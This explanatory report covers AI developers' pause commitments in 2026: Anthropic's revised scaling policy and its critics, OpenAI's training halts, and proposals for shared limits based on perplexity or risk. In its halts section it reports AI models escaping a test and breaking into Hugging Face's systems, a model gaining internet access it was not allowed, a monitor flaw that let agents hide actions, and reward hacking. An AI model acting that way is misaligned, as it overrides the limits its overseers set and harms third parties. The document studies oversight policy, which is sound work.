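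Karnofsky gave two further reasons, both based on experience with the old policy. One was the "grey zone", where a company can't show that a model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high. He thought a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded and make it easier for its competitors to raise money.

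His other reason was that the promise could distort Anthropic's assessments of its models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would require a very costly pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky was defending the change, but any company that decides for itself whether it must pause would have the same incentive. That could also be an argument for keeping the pause and letting someone else decide when it applies.

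The commitments changed as follows between the first policy and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| | Version 1.0, 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | A model is close to the next level and containment measures are not ready | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security is not in place | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
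| What allows it to resume | The next level is defined and its containment measures are in place | ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient for the model | A strong safety argument, safeguards that match competitors', or the loss of its lead, depending on the situation |
| How rivals affect the rule | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival poses a serious risk | Rivals' progress and safeguards determine whether the rule applies |

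Both situations in the last column concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. It must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

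Neither rule applies if a less careful rival is close behind, which is the situation people worry about most. To apply either rule, Anthropic would also have to know a lot about its competitors' unreleased models, and it concedes that it often won't. Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of intentions and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are fairly small.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. It clarified this in version 3.1, in April 2026. Later that year it delayed a training run, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

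In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and whether their benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to proceed. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to hold it accountable, must also approve the report.

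The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Karnofsky compares the Roadmap to running a race to beat your personal best instead of the world record. The comparison is apt as a point about motivation, but the old requirements were meant to describe what would make a model safe, however hard that was to achieve.

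### The present thresholds

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that help people who have basic technical training, and the other covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that sabotage by those systems could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research.

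A model crosses the fourth threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if the rate of AI progress doubles, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The doubling is relative to both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

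Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, so effective scaling grows ninefold. The rate would therefore have doubled if developers achieved an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

In July 2026 Anthropic added that the second test would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI had made it dramatically faster. The company wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, and argues that steady progress may stay steady. But AI could then do a large share of the research without meeting this test, if something else, such as a shortage of chips, held back the overall pace. Under version 2.2, a model needed only to do all the work of one entry-level remote researcher to reach the lower of two AI research thresholds. Anthropic would then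 have had to explain how it had brought the risks from a misaligned model down to acceptable levels.

Crossing the present threshold does not in itself require Anthropic to stop. The company must complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It must also examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish its findings, subject to outside review. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

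### A broken promise or an honest correction

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they argue that it is better for Anthropic to admit to constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow in practice. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they value the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models. However, they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that admits to high risk while justifying deployment will not cause the same alarm.

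Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest promises it could have kept regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. These would have been a small burden, so concern about falling behind rivals doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

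Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but objects that people had relied on the promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that the company was ready to pause if it could not defend against state-backed hackers. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that staff and much of the policy's original text had presented the commitments as far more binding than they proved to be, and called this poor judgement.

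Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. The old text did include that right, along with an escape clause, but the clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can now cross one first. He concludes that the company's remaining "commitments" are statements of intent, and has promised to admit he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but should still be held accountable for making the promise.

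The criticism later spread beyond people who follow these policies closely. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February withdrawal in support. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

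### Other developers and the law

Anthropic's old promise seems to have been unusually strong for the industry, judging by the low scores for halting policies in a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI. The researchers drew their criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and assessed how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The researchers also found that companies' commitments had weakened over time.

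OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level is one of the clearest still in writing. The company had not yet specified which safeguards and security would allow development to resume when it published the promise in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made a voluntary promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. They can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but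 lets them decide whether it includes a pause.

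## The halts of 2026 and the proposals for shared thresholds

In 2026 OpenAI twice halted some of its most advanced training for safety reasons, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. No government ordered these halts. They show what makes a company stop in practice, which can be quite different from the conditions it had written beforehand.

### OpenAI's first halt

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more secure form, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

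On 7 August, after a test of its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

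On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider halt, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned run of this type remained on hold, and OpenAI gave no date for starting it. The company first wanted to train and test at a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

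OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need at that point for a pause of its own.

The new monitoring system includes a small conditional pause. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is on anyone who wants to continue. Stopping a single activity is far less disruptive than stopping a training programme, but the rule's trigger and restart condition are also much clearer than those for the largest run.

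### The September halt

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and testing of its most capable models, after one of its research models gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

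Accounts of the cause differ. The KQED story, from the Associated Press, links the halt to OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. Reuters, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attributes the halt to the unauthorised internet access. Reuters's account fits the dates better. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day halt, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so the halt must have begun around 20 September, several days before the disclosure about government websites.

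Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. This exercise resembles the red-team test in Karnofsky's worked example, except that OpenAI set the test, ran it and decided that it had passed. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company also barred training runs from accessing the internet. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

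The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, published the results of an earlier review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The review found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

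Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later wrote that the September halt came "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company was willing to lose.

### Anthropic's delay and the question of triggers

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ortutay's report attributes the delay to safety concerns. A minimum delay would not by itself be a condition for restarting, since six weeks will pass whether or not the safety work succeeds.

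| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, disclosed 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | The Hugging Face incident, and test results for Astra | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Safety concerns |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning, and work that did not meet new security rules | Training and testing of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
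| How long | Two weeks for models intended for release; no end date for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Trigger fixed in advance? | Only for Astra | No | Apparently not |

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra comes closest to a conditional pause that worked as written. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before it built the model, and its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches that level. Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reported that the company was slowing development as the framework required. OpenAI acted when it could not rule the danger out, which is the more cautious way to read a trigger.

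The slowdown was brief and partial, though. Work that met the new security rules continued throughout. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, five weeks after the warning, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan. The safeguards may have been ready quickly, which is how an if-then commitment ought to work, or OpenAI may have set a standard it knew it could meet. Outsiders have little evidence to tell which, because the company chose the safeguards and judged whether they were sufficient.

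No written threshold accounts for the other halts. Two incidents prompted OpenAI to stop, and an incident is a later trigger than a test because the safeguards have already failed by the time it happens. In February, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, so its later delay looks like an ad hoc decision. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, so the one trigger that did work may be changed or dropped.

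### Attempts to stop together

When OpenAI announced its first halt, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Others in the industry had been calling for coordination for some time.

In June, four months after withdrawing its own promise, Anthropic called for a verifiable option to slow or pause AI development, though critics were doubtful. Such an option would let developers stop together and check that their rivals had stopped, but it would not commit anyone to stopping at a particular point. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers backed a statement on "pacing the frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without necessarily halting it,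 so that safety work can keep up.

Altman told OpenAI staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Later that month, OpenAI stopped without the other labs. Altman also asked the UN Security Council to support shared standards for the most advanced AI. President Trump refused the same month to put "brakes" on the technology.

The US government has since become somewhat more involved. AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure requires anyone to stop training.

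Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed case for pacing in two essays. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. He wrote that this was the main reason progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

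Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

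Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. The second step would need government help, because some agreements between competitors to slow down would raise legal problems.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) went further and outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier more generally. Unlike a capability threshold, a speed limit lets a developer reach any level of capability if it takes long enough. The fastest developer might still have to pause on reaching the limit, but it could then continue without showing that its next model was safe.

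In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. But he thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little use for extra time in 2023. He compares studying the dangers then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks.

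This is close to the argument for waiting in the 2023 debate, which held that time is worth more once researchers have stronger models to study. It is consistent with rejecting a pause if slowing down can gain that time without losing the lead over authoritarian states. But a slowdown also uses up the lead, though more gradually than a pause. If the lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants, the racing objection applies to his plan too, unless his third step succeeds.

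Amodei does leave one condition for stopping. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition depends on the company's own belief, which no outside evaluator can test.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI labs agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A lab could pass each threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

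The proposal has the outline of a conditional pause repeated at a series of levels, but several parts are missing. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two executives do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They do say it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of OpenAI's commitments so far, since a lab cannot break a limit that has no number. It is less fair to the design, which puts the burden of proof on developers at every step.

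Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a possible measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Labs would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, observes that Amodei's September call for a slower pace had left open how to measure it.

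### How perplexity works

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose it predicts two tokens, giving the right answer a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. Multiplying these gives 1/16, and the square root of that, 1/4, is the model's typical probability of being right. Perplexity is the inverse, so here it is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

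Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In this example it is about 1.39, and lower is better. OpenAI measures the loss of its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, as The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1 between those two points.

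Small differences in loss therefore matter a great deal, and they are arriving faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss would be about four months away at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one. Because the new rate is about seven times faster, a six-week halt would now hold back as much improvement in loss as a ten-month halt did before.

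As a trigger for a pause, perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that developers already track. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power does not. But neither measures danger directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A lab that set a perplexity limit in advance would be guessing what its models could do when they reached it.

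### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

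The first problem appears in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan uses. The difference came from training after pretraining, which perplexity does not measure. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit based on those scores would have reflected very little of the progress in that time.

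Labs are also hard to compare, because each measures loss on its own private code and models divide text into tokens differently. A lab that wanted to stay under a limit could make its model look weaker than it was by choosing harder test material or training on less text that resembles the test. Mowshowitz still thinks the scores are useful for following one company's progress from model to model.

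Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning is the most serious for a pause, because it concerns how labs would respond to a limit. If they could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's experience supports him to some extent. It paused reinforcement learning in August, and it has warned that models can learn to earn rewards without doing what their developers intended. A limit on perplexity alone would not have triggered that pause.

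Such a limit might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, at the same perplexity, models with published weights improved about 52 percent as much per year as the best such models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading labs, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to them, particularly because labs under a cap would work harder on every other way to improve their models.

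Kaplan also wants outside evaluators in the labs, which would address some of the gaming. OpenAI's published proposals include no such check. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki said "we must establish a stopping point", but he and Kaplan have not yet agreed on what to measure.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, has set out other options, including a cap on risk itself. Under such a cap, a developer would have to stop when the estimated chance of a catastrophe became too high, whatever the source of the danger. It could not avoid the limit by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but it could go further before reaching the limit if better safeguards lowered the estimate. However, no test can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way developers measure a model's loss. If one expert puts the chance at 0.5 percent and another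 at 5 percent, a 1 percent cap would allow training to continue under the first estimate but not the second, so the choice of expert would matter more than the number in the rule.
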